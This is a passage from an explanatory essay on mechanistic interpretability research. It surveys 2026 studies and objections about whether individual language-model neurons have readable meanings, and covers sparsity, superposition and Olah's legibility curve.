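The last row counts poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron in a modern language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata judges these two poles separately, which makes each one easier to describe. The models, tools and criteria also differ from row to row, so the table doesn't measure how much networks have improved.

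Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When its other activations seemed unrelated, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The software missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary.

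### Goodfire's three tests

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper published on November 10. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others idle.

A neuron in such a model calculates two numbers from its input, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them. The product is its activation. The neuron then adds

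activation × w

to the model's running record of the text, where w is a list of numbers that training has fixed. The gate is close to zero for most inputs, which keeps the neuron quiet. When the gate is open, a negative up value makes the activation negative, and the neuron adds the opposite of w.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at any one time. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero on each run, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in its top or bottom three percent.

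Next they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several roles; for example, a neuron for Colorado was also occasionally used for tornadoes.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them in ordinary language. Another model then had to predict a neuron's behaviour from its description alone.

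- It could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and inserted simulated activations in its place, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could repair at best.
- From the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

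The 95 percent result is the weakest of these, because random text is easy to rule out. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Denver from random passages even if the neuron responded to every American state. A harder test would use passages about Utah. The simulation is more demanding, since it has to predict the activation strength at each token, but it covers only strong activations. Writing new passages comes closest to testing legibility, because the description has to work on text that had not been run through the model before.

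Tigges and colleagues don't claim that every neuron has one meaning, and they describe some as genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study dated November 23, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. It described a neuron's w using the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic had introduced the J-lens that July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

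One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its only effect on the output is to make "John" more likely, though the inputs that activate it look unrelated. An automatic description based on those inputs doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have several meanings if it adds different concepts in different texts, so the figure doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons have a single meaning. It also isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90 percent, which counts the jobs of a pole over many texts.

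They also tested two other objections to studying neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the model does spread facts over many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which means people can still interpret them.

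A companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether such readings are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's w to the model's activations steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are good evidence that many of the readings are right, because a mistaken label would have led to the wrong neuron.

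### The objections

Cammarata's essay drew high praise, and one reader called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* also reports several dismissals. Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that the field can explain less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

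In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people built them and can inspect everything in them. But he could not yet point to a case in which interpretability had made AI safer, and said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour. A better unit of analysis does not by itself show that interpretability makes AI safer.

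Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right. Cammarata counted neurons whose main function he could state, but a model's behaviour depends on how millions of them combine. Similarly, someone who can define nine-tenths of the words in a tax code may still be unable to work out a company's tax.

Cammarata has conceded part of this. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

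In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, had proposed a stricter way of scoring such methods, which was to convert any rise in loss into the training computation it wastes. A 2020 study of OpenAI's models found that loss is roughly proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.05. By that rule, Goodfire's 2.9 percent rise in loss makes a model about as good as one trained with a little over half the computation. The wasted share of computation is therefore larger than 2.9 percent, but much smaller than Bushnaq estimated for a sparse autoencoder in a single layer.

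Gao also asked for explanations that are necessary and sufficient for a feature to be active. An explanation that only distinguishes the passages that activate a neuron from random text doesn't meet that standard.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The money at stake is a reason to want outside checks, and one came within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent.

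| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons that contribute to a single token would take more than three days at one label a second.

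inneratom-ai also questions Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, a group of neurons that handles every token, untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

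These results show that a model can become harder to describe briefly as a whole while its parts stay readable. They do not cast doubt on the labels themselves.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises another objection, pointing out that people want interpretability most when models do something unexpected and asking how well Goodfire's descriptions hold up on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Testing the last of these would be especially useful here, because researchers used exactly that kind of text to find the smoothing circuits in small transformers. A neuron's usual meaning may also tell us little when the symbols have no meaning outside the prompt.

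Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and still account for a model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work and concluded that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders. The autumn 2026 claim was therefore less surprising than the headlines implied. The earlier work also supports that claim, because it reached a similar result by a different method.

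### Where superposition may survive

The theory doesn't settle the dispute either. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that when concepts occur rarely and neurons can't have negative activity, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons. If there are too few, it spreads concepts over many neurons, as superposition predicts. Which case applies depends on how many concepts a model needs, and nobody has counted them. Cammarata's small image networks should have been short of neurons, yet he found broader concepts in them and no mixtures of unrelated ones. The networks may have learned fewer concepts.

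*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that concepts overlap in the running record that all of a transformer's layers read from and write to, but mostly not in its neurons. The record has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, so compression is much more useful there. Linsefors also expects that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Anthropic's researchers were right that models use superposition, and Cammarata is right that people can often read the neurons without untangling them first.

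### Readable neurons and unnamed procedures

None of these studies tested whether neurons together carry out a known algorithm. A label such as "Colorado" or "makes John more likely" describes one part of the model, much as "adds one to a counter" describes a line of code but not the program it belongs to.

The studies of neurons also leave out attention. Induction heads and the circuits that resemble Jelinek–Mercer smoothing consist of attention heads, so a researcher could label every neuron perfectly and still miss them.

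*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies small groups of neurons rather than single ones. A group counts as necessary if switching it off substantially changes the model's prediction, and as sufficient if switching off the other neurons in the same layers leaves the prediction largely unchanged. In one example, six neurons, together with four that are always active, were enough to keep the prediction nearly intact. The paper also cites work from 2026 that found 28 readable neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that implement a form of base-10 addition.

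Such cases may be unusual. For many prompts, the search found no small group that explained the prediction. As with the attribution graphs, the search may have missed one, or the model may not have one. Even finding a small group may not settle how the model computes its answer. Researchers could describe the neurons that language models use for ordinary sums, but still disagreed about whether those neurons perform one organised calculation or make many separate contributions to the answer.

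### Testing Olah's curve

Olah suggested that models become confusing as they grow stronger, then clearer up to about human level, and then increasingly alien. Nanda objects in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* that the smallest language models are fairly easy to understand. One-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, while tiny image networks are very hard to interpret.

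The post's author replied that this might still fit the curve, with one-layer transformers on the easy left side and all larger ones somewhere in the valley. But the curve is then hard to refute, because nobody has said how strong a language model must be to leave the valley.

Olah's own evidence was his impressions of different networks. He found a network that recognises handwritten digits easy to understand without a hidden layer and very hard with one. Large image networks for simple pictures were slightly easier than that, AlexNet was easier again, and InceptionV1 was easier still. Besides confused concepts, he listed overfitting, superposition and peculiarities of vision as possible causes. He thought superposition was the main cause in language models, so that explanation also needs revising if Cammarata is right about neurons.

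A commenter on the post pointed to a more systematic test, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel. They showed people images that strongly activate some unit of a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People who understand the unit should choose correctly. Across nine networks and more than 130,000 answers, neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the task easier. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

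This is evidence against the idea that models generally become more legible as they get stronger, at least for images. It also seems to conflict with Cammarata's claim that later designs made networks clearer, but the two comparisons differ. Cammarata changed the design while holding size and data fixed, and his most striking result concerns the last layer, which he judged himself. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from whole networks and relied on people with no stake in the answer. Both found that size alone made little difference, so strength may be the wrong quantity to plot legibility against.

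Another commenter proposed plotting the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, instead of the share. The amount could rise while the share falls towards zero. Nobody has measured either one consistently across language models of different sizes. inneratom-ai's figures show how many neurons a prediction needs, not how many of those neurons people understand.

Testing the far end of the curve requires a system that is much better than people at something. One such system is the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without human examples. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found, using probes, that its network represents many concepts human players use. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

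They compared the network's activations along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with those along worse lines, and searched for a direction that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and the concept it represented was teachable. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and checked whether it then found the stronger version's moves in new positions.

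Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles built from these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. With so few players, some of the gain could have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. Still, it is the best evidence so far that people can learn concepts no human knew before, as Olah had hoped when asked about AlphaGo Zero.

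The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples rather than definitions, so they could use a concept even if nobody could state it as a rule. They learned nothing about how the network computes it. The researchers had also discarded every concept that the weaker program failed to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on concepts that nobody could teach.
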